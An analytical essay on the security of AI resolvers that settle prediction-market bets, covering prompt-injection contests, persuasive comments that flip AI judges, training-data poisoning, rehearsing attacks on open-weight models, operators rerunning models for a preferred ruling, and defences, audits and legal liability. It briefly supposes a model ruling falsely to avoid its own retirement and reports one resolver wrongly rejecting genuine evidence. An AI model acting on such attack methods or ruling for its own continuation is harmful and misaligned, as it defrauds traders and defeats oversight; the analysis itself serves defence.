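Text written by skilled attackers misleads AI models more often than the average web page does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 AI models to do something harmful, such as hiding an urgent email from its recipient. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model's final answer also gave no sign of the manipulation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't apply directly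 to a resolver, because participants were trying to trigger actions rather than change verdicts. But the successful attacks show that a normal-looking explanation is poor evidence that nobody interfered with a ruling.

Newer models resist injection much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser-based test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic lists resistance to injection as its largest improvement in AI agent safety.

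Even a 2% attack success rate may be too high for a resolver when shares are very cheap. If a trader buys 20,000 shares at half a cent each, as in the Paris weather market, and spends another $100 on the attack, the total cost is $200. A 2% chance of winning $20,000 is worth $400, so the attack is profitable on average.

A low attack success rate can also depend on which attacks the testers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers could bypass published defences by tailoring their methods to them. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of those defences had previously been reported to have an attack success rate of zero.

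### Wording that sways a judge

An attacker may not need to plant a false fact. Researchers have long known that models acting as judges respond to irrelevant features of a text. In an extreme case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time.

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) turned this weakness into a deliberate attack in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. Their target was Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns only a probability, a choice or a score. They added up to ten short comments, clearly labelled as coming from outsiders, and used a second model to remove any comment that contained a new fact. This left only arguments about how to read the facts already on record. In one example, two comments changed Jev's rating of a sarcastic film review from negative, which was correct, to neutral.

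The comments reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and between 47% and 67% of those made by five similar models. Hidden commands steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions, so a model can resist almost all such commands and still often be misled by comments.

This attack works well on contracts with vague wording, such as the one on whether Zelensky wore a suit. Reinterpreting agreed facts is a normal way to argue about such contracts, so a platform could hardly ban comments that do it.

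Wang and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance Gate. It runs the model with and without the outsiders' comments, and if the two rulings differ, it keeps the one based on trusted material alone. This blocks the attack by design, and it would work for a resolver that reads a fixed official record alongside a public discussion thread. It's much less useful when the evidence comes from an open web search, because somebody must first decide which websites count as trusted.

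#### Tone, popularity and false authority

Platforms may be tempted to use models like Jev because they are cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) put their cost at about one thirty-seventh that of 2026 chat models used as judges. The researchers tested eight models like Jev on picking the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight also changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the 2026 chat models rarely did.

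Several of the cheap models favored an answer after reading that most people preferred it. A model with this weakness could become biased toward Yes just by reading a news story that Yes was trading at 90 cents.

Planted text may mislead an AI judge even when the judge can check the facts for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that had to decide whether a program had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived. It still ruled that the program had failed, because of a note in which a supposed expert falsely reported a problem.

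Commercial safeguards have also failed. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of Alibaba's PAI-Judge service, whose internal defences stopped the usual attacks. But when researchers combined persuasive text with a long stretch of irrelevant material, the average score rose from about 1.5 to over 6. The survey also found that judges were easier to manipulate on translation than on mathematics. Market contracts probably vary in a similar way, since it is harder to argue about a football score than about the meaning of "permanent".

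### Material planted in training data

An attacker could also publish false material years earlier, hoping that an AI company trains a model on it. The experiments above didn't measure how well this works, because they only changed what an already trained model read. Guerra and colleagues explicitly excluded training data.

Hall objects that such an attack is too slow and uncertain to be worthwhile. This is convincing for a one-off event, because nobody planting text in 2024 could have known that a contract would depend on Zelensky's jacket in June 2025.

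But an attacker who can write the contract, as on Delphi, doesn't have to predict it. They could plant material on many subjects, wait for a new model, test which falsehoods it had absorbed, and then open a contract on one of them. They would still risk the money spent on planting, but not the money spent on shares, because they would bet only after finding a falsehood the model had absorbed.

A more general bias could be useful to an attacker for longer. If training had taught a model to treat an obscure news site as reliable, the site's owner could exploit that trust in any later contract the site reported on. A model that searches the web would often find better evidence, though, so the bias should matter most for events that few other outlets cover.

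### Rehearsing the attack

An attacker can test misleading text on a fixed public model before betting. If the weights are public too, the attacker can do this on a private computer without anyone knowing. By contrast, whoever flooded UMA's Discord server during the minerals vote had to do it in front of the people they wanted to persuade.

Practice also lets the attacker avoid bad bets. Let *r* be the chance of finding a fake that works in rehearsal, and *t* the chance that such a fake also works on the day. Rehearsing costs *R*. If it succeeds, the attacker spends *C* on planting the fake and buys *N* shares at price *p*. The expected profit is

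*r*[*N*(*t* − *p*) − *C*] − *R*.

Suppose only one attack in 20 can be made to work in rehearsal, and 60% of those also work on the day. The attacker would buy 100,000 shares at 10 cents, pay $700 to plant the fake and pay $300 to rehearse. The expected profit is

0.05 × ($50,000 − $700) − $300 = $2,165.

Without rehearsal, the attacker would have to buy the shares without knowing whether the fake was likely to work. If fakes that would have failed in rehearsal also fail in the real attack, the overall chance of success is 3%, and the attacker loses $7,700 on average. A model that resists 95% of attacks can therefore still be worth attacking if the attacker can rehearse.

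In tests of real models, attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Practice doesn't guarantee success, however. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The actual success rate was much lower even after 200 attempts, presumably because no variation worked on some of the tasks. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

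Keeping the exact model secret would give only limited protection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks on one openly available AI judge also worked on another. An attacker could therefore practise on a similar model and have a reasonable chance of success against the real one.

#### What defenders can do in advance

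Defenders can also practice these attacks in advance. Anthropic tests its browser assistant with an automated attacker that tries and combines many injection techniques. Gray Swan has repeated its public contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several AI companies are also funding a large public bounty for injection attacks on working AI agents. A platform could run a similar contest on its resolver and pay for planted text that fools it, before bettors find the same attacks.

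The attacker has an advantage over the platform because the attacker needs only one fake that works on one contract, while the platform has to protect every contract. The platform also has to fix any weaknesses before trading opens, because nobody can repair a locked model afterwards.

A better defence is that attackers can't fully test a live web search in advance, so one whose planted page works on Monday can't be sure that the model will even see it on Friday. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the most useful single page for the attack came up in only 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the program. Guerra and colleagues asked three chatbots the same questions every day, and it took 25 days before all three treated the planted pages the same way as on the previous day in more than 80% of cases.

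If the contract limits the model to three named pages, an attacker can copy all three and test the attack under almost exactly the conditions of the real ruling. If the contract lets the model search the whole web, such tests are less reliable, but the attacker can publish the planted text almost anywhere. A short list of sources that outsiders can't edit would be safer than either option, where such sources exist.

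### Opponents with money at stake

No one in either experiment tried to expose the fakes or had a reason to. Genuine evidence was still available, since Chen and colleagues left most of the real search results in place, and real evidence heavily outnumbered the fakes in the study by He and colleagues. In a market, everyone who holds shares in No has a reason to find and expose a fake, and they can phone the mayor's office and publish a denial. Published success rates therefore probably overstate the danger for a large contract that many people are watching.

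This protection is weakest in small markets and just before a ruling. A trader with $50 at stake may not spend an evening checking obscure websites. People who look only at the visible page can also miss a hidden instruction. Even if opponents find the fake, their denial has to reach the search results before the model runs, and Guerra and colleagues' new pages took up to two days to get into Google.

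Traders on the other side may also respond with fakes. The model would then have two sets of invented sources, and a cautious model might refuse to rule. That would help a trader who had bought cheap shares in the hope of a 50–50 split.

A resolver can also be too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' main test. But when they asked it ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, with no fakes present, it wrongly denied in eight cases that the program or its add-ons were genuine. A resolver that makes this mistake might rule No on an unfamiliar event that really happened. Someone betting on No could try to encourage the mistake by surrounding a genuine report with crude imitations, although these studies did not test that tactic.

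#### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the studies above documents anyone planting text to fool an AI resolver that was settling real bets. This is weak evidence that such resolvers are safe, because few have controlled any money. Gensyn's Delphi does settle real bets with an AI resolver, but it launched only in 2026.

People have already used similar methods to sell products. After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, a medical supplement forum recognised that it was a target for posts meant to influence AI answers and changed its moderation rules. The team then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. Altering a single search result made the research program recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time.

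## Who controls the AI resolver and who answers for its rulings

People write an AI resolver's prompt, choose its sources, run it and decide when to replace it. Any of them could bet on a market it resolves or take money from someone who has, and a trader who controls the resolver doesn't need to fool it. Hall argues in the a16z crypto essay that a language model has no financial stake in a contract and "can't be bribed", but that is true only of the model itself.

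### The people around the model

The table assumes Hall's design, in which the model and prompt are locked before betting opens.

| Person | Possible interference | Possible gain | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | Slants a definition | Profit on an early bet | The prompt, if it is public |
| Whoever picks the sources | Leaves out an outlet likely to contradict a bet | Profit on an early bet | The list of sources, but not the reason for it |
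| Operator, who runs the model | Reruns it until the answer suits, or swaps in another model | Profit on a bet, or a bribe | Server logs, which the operator controls |
| Supplier, who trains and often hosts the model | Changes the model but keeps its name, or adds hidden instructions | Little for a large company, but an employee could bet | Internal records that traders can't see |
| Whoever replaces a retired model | Picks the replacement that gives the preferred answer | Profit on a bet, or a bribe | An announcement, but no record of private trials |
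| Holder of an override | Reverses the ruling | Profit on a bet, a bribe, or the goodwill of a big customer | A public record, if the override runs on a blockchain |

Bribing one of these people could cost far less than buying a token vote. Suppose a trader holds 1 million Yes shares that are about to become worthless and pays an engineer at the operator $200,000 to interfere. The bribe costs 20 cents a share, so it pays off on average if it raises the chance of a Yes ruling by more than 20 percentage points. Buying enough UMA tokens to control a vote would have cost at least $19 million at the May 2026 price.

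A large AI company has little reason to fix a bet, but one of its employees might. The employee could add an instruction that traders never see, just as somebody at the Institute for the Study of War altered the Myrnohrad map. If the model's weights are secret, traders know the model only by its version name and have to trust that the supplier hasn't changed anything while keeping the same name.

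Suppliers also withdraw old models, sometimes before a long contract ends. Somebody then has to choose a replacement while traders hold positions. That person can try several candidates on the contract before announcing one. A platform can avoid this by naming a successor before betting opens, or by using a model with open weights, which anybody can download and keep.

Removing the override would protect traders from whoever holds it, but would leave them stuck with obvious mistakes. Gensyn describes a 2019 case in which a Chainlink node gave the crypto platform Synthetix a wrong exchange rate for the Korean won because the underlying data was wrong. Traders exploited the mistake until people noticed it and reversed the trades. Hall wants people to deal with such mistakes through general rules instead of case by case. Even a general rule can favour somebody if its author knows which open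 contracts it will affect, so rule changes should apply only to contracts that open later.

### Why identical prompts can give different rulings

Bankless explains that the chips that run language models do thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish varies from run to run. The order matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

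Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. But a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and when two words score almost the same, a tiny difference can change which one it writes. The rest of its reasoning may then differ. Operators also often add randomness to the choice of words deliberately, and a model that searches the web may find different pages each time.

An appeal from the losing side is hard to judge when the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model rules correctly on a contract, but would give the wrong answer in 5% of runs, independently each time. A losing trader who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one favourable answer. That answer is poor evidence of a bad ruling, because the trader would probably get one even if the ruling was correct.

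A fairer appeal would fix the number of reruns in advance and take the majority answer. With nine runs and the same 5% error rate, the majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 appeals. But reruns can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

A dishonest operator can exploit the same variation by running the model in private up to 20 times, stopping when it gives the answer they want, and publishing a genuine record of that run. If the model errs in 5% of runs, the operator has a 64% chance of obtaining a false ruling.

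Gensyn's mathematics assumes a neutral ruling, so it doesn't cover an operator who reruns the model and chooses the ruling that suits a bet. With a 95% voting threshold, the vulnerability would rise from 4.75% to 0.64 × 0.95, or 61%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model's errors are not independent from run to run. Gensyn claims only that committing the weights and fixing the prompt approximates neutrality, and an operator's freedom to rerun the model is one reason the approximation can fail.

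### Proving which model ran

Traders can check an operator's work most directly by repeating it exactly. EigenAI, a service for running AI models, aims to make this possible with custom mathematical software that runs calculations in a fixed order. It also requires everyone who runs or checks a model to use the same type of chip. Bankless reports the company's claim that all 10,000 test runs matched, with little loss of speed. That result is consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 0.03%.

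EigenAI accepts a result by default but allows a period for challenges. If someone challenges a result, independent verifiers repeat the run inside secure hardware. If their output differs, the operator loses money from a bond, and the challenger and verifiers get paid.

The bond has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a false ruling would earn the operator $1 million, and there is a 90% chance that somebody challenges it. The bond must exceed about $111,000, because the operator has a 10% chance of gaining $1 million and a 90% chance of losing the bond. If the chance of a challenge is only 50%, the bond must exceed $1 million.

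There are other ways to check which model ran, and each depends on trusting something different.

| Method | What it can establish | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with reproducible runs | Anybody with the right chip can repeat the ruling | Reruns are cheap, but checkers need matching hardware and the original evidence |
| Secure hardware | A chip signs a statement of which code it ran | Traders must trust the chip's maker, and somebody with physical access may be able to break its protection |
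| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, without a rerun | Producing a proof for a large model takes far more computation than the ruling itself |
| Supplier's signed record | The supplier vouches for the model's version and output | Traders must trust the supplier |

Repeating a ruling need not cost much. Kota reports that UMA's bot costs half a cent per question, so 100 reruns would cost 50 cents. A larger model that reads many pages would cost more, but still little compared with a contract worth millions. Secret weights are a bigger obstacle than cost, because outsiders can't repeat a ruling without the supplier's help. A platform may therefore have to choose between a stronger closed model and a weaker one that traders can check.

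If a model would rule wrongly in 5% of runs, a ruling that everybody can reproduce still has a 5% chance of being wrong. The operator must not be able to choose the seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. The platform could take the seed from a public source of random numbers after the contract's deadline.

None of these methods proves that the operator gave the model all the relevant evidence. An operator who leaves out the one page that contradicts a bet can still produce a valid proof. Several independent parties could search at a set time and publish copies of what they found, so traders could see what the operator had left out.

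### Models that judge their own makers

Suppose an OpenAI model resolves a contract that pays Yes if OpenAI releases a new model by 31 December. The company controls the release, writes the announcement that serves as evidence, and runs the resolver. An employee who had bet on the contract would have three ways to influence the outcome.

The model could also favour its maker without any interference, perhaps because it learned from the company's own account of its products. A platform can test for this before it lists the contract by writing 200 fictional cases, giving the model each case twice with the maker's name and another company's swapped, and counting how often the ruling changes. If 15 changes favour the maker and 5 favour the other company, that would be fairly strong evidence of bias, since an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

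Using another company's model is a sensible precaution, but that company may be a competitor or an investor. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic. If a contract asks which company has the best AI model, every major supplier has an interest in the answer. An open-weight model run by someone other than its maker would at least prevent the maker from changing it after betting opened.

A model might pursue aims of its own in a ruling, though this is speculation. A contract on whether a company will retire a model, or whether a government will restrict AI, would give a model with such aims a reason to rule falsely. The accuracy tests by Chainlink, Kota, and Wen and colleagues weren't designed to detect this. The risk that someone bribes the operator doesn't depend on models having their own aims, and is a more immediate reason for caution.

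### Traders who share a model with the judge

AI systems now forecast well enough to be serious traders. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

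Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots didn't help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

That individual edge may explain why Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in July that AI was still far behind Metaculus's professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was more favourable to AI the same month, using a separate benchmark that compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

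A trader who uses the same model as the resolver can predict its mistakes without tampering with anything. Suppose an event has happened and Yes trades at 95 cents, but the trader's copy of the model rules No. If the copy predicts the resolver's ruling 80% of the time in such cases, a No share that costs 5 cents is worth 80 cents. The trader's purchases would push the price towards the false ruling. Other traders might notice and investigate, or they might take the move as evidence that the event hadn't happened.

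Sharing a model could do more harm when a wrong ruling is corrected only if somebody challenges it. If the traders who watch for errors all use the resolver's model, they will tend to make the same mistake and see nothing to dispute. Checking with a different model would still miss many errors, because models tend to fail on the same questions. If DeepSeek had been the resolver in Kota's test and everybody had checked its rulings with Llama, more than three-quarters of its errors would have looked correct.

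A model might also be more easily persuaded by text it wrote. If so, traders could gain an advantage by using the resolver's model to write their evidence instead of writing it themselves. A platform could measure this by having several models and people write up the same facts, then checking whether the resolver's rulings depend on the writer. Asking the resolver to pick the best-written version would be a weaker test, because a preference for its own prose might not change its rulings.

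### Who pays for a wrong ruling

With an AI resolver, losing traders could blame the model's supplier as well as Polymarket, whose terms disclaim responsibility, but they would usually have no contract with the supplier. They would probably have a stronger claim if someone had interfered with the model than if it had misread the news.

A contract's wording can determine whether a ruling is legally wrong. If a contract pays "when the named model outputs Yes", the platform can argue that it did what it promised, even if the event never happened. If it pays "when the event happens, as determined by the named model", a trader has a better argument that the payout still depends on the event itself. Hall's emphasis on predictability fits the first version, but many traders would probably assume they were buying the second.

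Polymarket's US exchange and Kalshi have federal obligations that Polymarket's international platform does not have. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, traders can sue a registered exchange for losses caused by its failure to enforce its own rules, but they have to prove bad faith. They would struggle to do so if the exchange ran an approved model once, as its rules required, even if the ruling was absurd. Secretly running the model 20 times to get a preferred answer would look much more like bad faith.

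Some platforms might prefer to call AI rulings arbitration, because US courts seldom overturn arbitrators' awards. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that courts can generally set an award aside only if arbitrators exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally can't examine the arbitrators' reasoning. But the Federal Arbitration Act dates from 1925, and Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubts that courts would have to enforce an award that no human had signed.

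US courts haven't settled the matter. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 because it raised no federal question and the amount in dispute was below $75,000. Many small bettors would face the same obstacle in federal court.

### How formal arbitration uses AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of private dispute resolution, has built a tool called the AI Arbitrator. It is for two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties have to agree to use it. It began with construction cases and now covers commercial ones too. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and *AI Arbitrator* page describe which tasks the software does and which people do.

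| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the arbitrator | Picks a person from the AAA's roster | The arbitrator discloses conflicts, and the AAA removes the arbitrator if a party objects |
| Submissions | Summarises the claims, evidence and law | The parties check the summaries and comment on them |
| Analysis | Identifies and analyses the key issues | The arbitrator reviews and edits the work |
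| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it |

The AAA describes the AI's role differently in its rules and on its website. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but on the website the AAA says that the tool does not decide cases on its own. A human arbitrator always makes the final decision, but one who only approves the AI's draft has left most of that decision to the software. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The AAA could address this by publishing how often its arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome.

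There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system hadn't produced an award by March 2026. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution, but this figure may come from tests instead of real disputes. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same range in October 2025 as a finding from early testing.

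The October page also makes the human arbitrator responsible for correcting the AI's mistakes. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors but can't reconsider the decision. An arbitrator who approves a bad draft risks a damaged reputation and a court challenge to the award, but under the rules, neither the arbitrator nor the AAA can be held liable for damages.

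Betting platforms could copy the AAA's practice of letting both sides correct the AI's summary of the evidence before anyone rules. The full procedure would be too slow and expensive for most contracts. Filing a claim costs $2,500, and the main deadlines add up to about nine weeks if both sides use all their time, compared with four to six days for a disputed contract on Polymarket. The full procedure might still make sense for a few contracts with many millions of dollars at stake.

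#### Limits on delegation

A Canadian court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator relied on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* the first publicly reported case of its kind. A clinic had claimed C$1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. None of the legal sources cited in the award existed.

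The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, said he had decided the case and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and failed to check them. The court still found that he had improperly delegated the decision. It accepted that an arbitrator may use AI as a judge uses a law clerk, and that minor or peripheral use need not invalidate an award. But in this case the invented sources were the only legal authorities supporting his reasoning. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award in the United States.

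Other places restrict delegation by statute. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The law forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). The AAA opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A court may have to decide whether an arbitrator who approves the AI's "preliminary decision" has delegated part of the process. Before the bill passed, Horton warned that a state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

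These restrictions apply to arbitrators, but a platform could argue that its resolver only determines whether a contract's condition has been met. That would avoid the ban on delegation, but the platform would lose the protection that courts give to arbitration awards.

The Quebec court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days, which was practical because both were still available and the health authority hadn't paid out. On a blockchain, the winners of a bet may be anonymous and may move their money within minutes. Traders therefore need time to appeal an AI resolver's ruling before the contract pays, since a court may be unable to recover the money afterwards.

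## Detecting and resisting manipulation

An appeal period protects traders only if somebody notices that a ruling looks wrong before the market pays out. Warning signs can appear in the trading records, in the sources or in the resolver's logs of what it read. Exchanges have put most of their publicised effort into trading records, mainly to catch insiders.

A manipulator's bets look much like an insider's. The insider has learned how a contract will settle before other traders know, while the manipulator expects to decide how it settles. Tools for detecting insiders should therefore help detect manipulators, but the studies below searched for insiders, not for false rulings.

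### What trading records show

Anyone can read Polymarket's blockchain to see when an account first traded, what it bought and at what price. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, used these records to score each wallet-market pair on five signals: whether the bet was large compared with other people's, whether it was large for that trader, whether it made money, how soon before the event it came, and whether the trader bet only one way. They flagged 210,718 pairs, with about $143 million in unusual profits over two years. One account made about $553,000 on a US-Israeli strike on Iran after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke.

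The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, but profit was one of the five signals used to flag them, so the method partly selected for winners. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence without knowing what each trader knew.

A simpler test looks for accounts opened for a single bet. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reviews a version by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that flags an account if it opened within seven days before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event and nothing else, made at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. The test flagged 1,950 accounts with a median profit of $2,758.

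One of those accounts made exactly the profit that US prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier charged with using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Gomez-Cram and colleagues used the Maduro bets to motivate the test.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* focuses on long shots, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Earlier work by the group found that more than half of such bets on military contracts won, whereas fairly priced bets would win at most 35% of the time. The group's full report, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. The wallets made about $8 million in total, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its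 Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

None of these three screens would have flagged the $119 bet on the Paris temperature, which paid over $21,000. Mitts and Ofir leave out positions below $500, and the other two screens start at $1,000 and $2,500. A screen for manipulation should set its minimum by potential winnings instead of the stake, because attackers get the best return on very cheap shares.

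Traders can also evade these screens. A trader can split $10,000 among eleven new accounts to keep each below $1,000, or add a $5 bet on a football match so that an account has traded on more than one event. ForkLog reports that nine accounts made over $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on US military operations, and placed small losing bets to avoid attention. An exchange can check whether accounts share devices or a source of funds, but outsiders reading the blockchain can check only the funds.

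#### Measuring a leak in one contract

Nechepurenko has also developed a score for the contract instead of the trader. Let *p*₀ be the opening price of Yes, *p*₁ the price one minute before the event became public, and *p*₂ the final value, which is $1 for Yes. The score is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(*p*₂ − *p*₀).

If Yes opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the news and paid $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, meaning half of the price movement came before the news became public.

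Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, could compute the score for only 88 of 12,708 contracts, and for only one of 32 contracts from documented insider cases. In 14 of those 32, the wording was too ambiguous to establish what would count as the event. Vague contracts are therefore harder to police as well as to settle. A false ruling that an event happened creates a further problem, because there is no event date.

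### Detection rates and false alarms

Polymarket announced on 30 April 2026 that it would use tools from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026). Polymarket describes a model for detecting "patterns consistent with insider knowledge" and tools for preparing evidence for the police and regulators. The announcement doesn't include a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

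By October, Polymarket had a team of 16 investigators and a separate system for watching election bets. Shana Bautista, who leads the team, said it was getting "hundreds of alerts a day", according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). If that means 300, each investigator has about 19 a day, or 25 minutes each in an eight-hour day. Bautista declined to discuss the criteria, citing the security of the system. That is a good reason to keep them secret, but Polymarket could still publish how many alerts turn out to be justified.

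Kalshi publishes more numbers, though they aren't detection rates either. Between January and March 2026, its staff investigated over 150 suspected cases of insider trading, stopped more than 100 trades that might have used inside information, and referred 20 or more cases to law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1*. In an earlier statement quoted by InGame, the company said it had conducted more than 200 investigations in a year, of which over a dozen had become active cases. Most of those investigations apparently went no further, but that doesn't prove the traders were innocent.

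Kalshi uses federal campaign records to stop campaign staff from betting on their own races, but NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* found a staffer who appeared in those records and had traded anyway. In May, the House Oversight Committee's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Letter* (2026) asked the company for its flagging criteria, thresholds and referral outcomes.

To calculate a detection rate, an exchange needs to know how many attacks it missed. It could estimate the rate by paying people to stage mock attacks with small sums and counting how many its surveillance team catches. If the team flagged 40 of 50 mock attacks, the detection rate would be 80% for those tactics, though real attackers might use others.

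#### Who sets off false alarms

Nechepurenko lists several kinds of innocent trader whose accounts look like a one-time insider's. A newcomer may join for a famous event and then lose interest. A careful trader may open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. Someone may have read the public news faster than everyone else. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also found that large traders and bots copy the bets of likely insiders, so they hold the same shares without knowing why the first buyer wanted them.

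Even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 10 of 10,000 contracts, and an alarm that monitors trading flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 4% of its alerts are real.

A second, independent check removes most false alarms. If a comparison of sources also flags 90% of attacked contracts but only 1% of honest ones, about 8 attacked contracts and 2 honest ones fail both tests, so about 80% of the alerts are real. Requiring both tests to fail before raising an alert misses one more attack than the first test alone.

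Freezing accounts because of trading patterns alone could also make prices less accurate. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that about 3% of accounts drive most of the movement towards accurate prices. One of the researchers reports in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prediction markets forecast 78% of company earnings outcomes correctly a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. An exchange that drove away all its unusually well-informed traders would lose much of that advantage. A trading alert is a better reason to check the evidence than to withhold someone's winnings.

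### What a comparison of sources can show

A platform can check a weather station for tampering by recording how far its readings usually differ from its neighbours' and raising an alert when the gap becomes unusual. If the gap normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a sudden 4°C departure from the usual gap is eight standard deviations, which is enough to justify phoning the station's operator. A local storm or a broken sensor can also cause an unusual gap, so an alert doesn't prove tampering.

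Comparing a sensor with neighbouring stations catches crude tampering, like the apparent heating of the Paris sensor, but it can miss a small change that alters the outcome. Suppose a contract rounds the day's high to a whole degree and the true high is 21.4°C. An attacker who warms the sensor by 0.2°C changes the official high from 21°C to 22°C, and the difference from neighbouring stations still looks normal. Contracts with many narrow temperature bands give attackers more boundaries to exploit.

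Maps and news reports need a different comparison, because their publishers can honestly disagree. A platform can save dated copies and look for a change that appears just before a contract settles and disappears soon afterwards. The Myrnohrad edit would have fitted that pattern only after somebody removed it. To raise an alert before settlement, the platform would have had to rely on the fact that nobody had reported an advance.

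### What a resolver's logs can show

An AI resolver can leave a much better record of its evidence than a crowd of voters can. The operator can save each search query, the full text of the pages the model read, when it read them, and the ruling from each run. Investigators can then look for pages created after the dispute began and passages edited since an earlier copy.

Operators can also remove one page at a time and run the model again. If the model rules Yes with all ten pages and No without the seventh, the ruling depends on the seventh page, and the operator should find out who wrote it. UMA's bot costs half a cent per question, so eleven runs at that rate would cost about 6 cents. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the operator should repeat any run that gives a different ruling.

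An attacker can defeat this test by planting three pages, because two remain when the operator removes one. Removing every combination of up to three pages from ten takes 176 runs, including the original, and costs only 88 cents at the same price. But the extra runs would produce more false alarms. Many true facts come from one official announcement, and removing that announcement and two articles based on it would reverse an honest ruling too.

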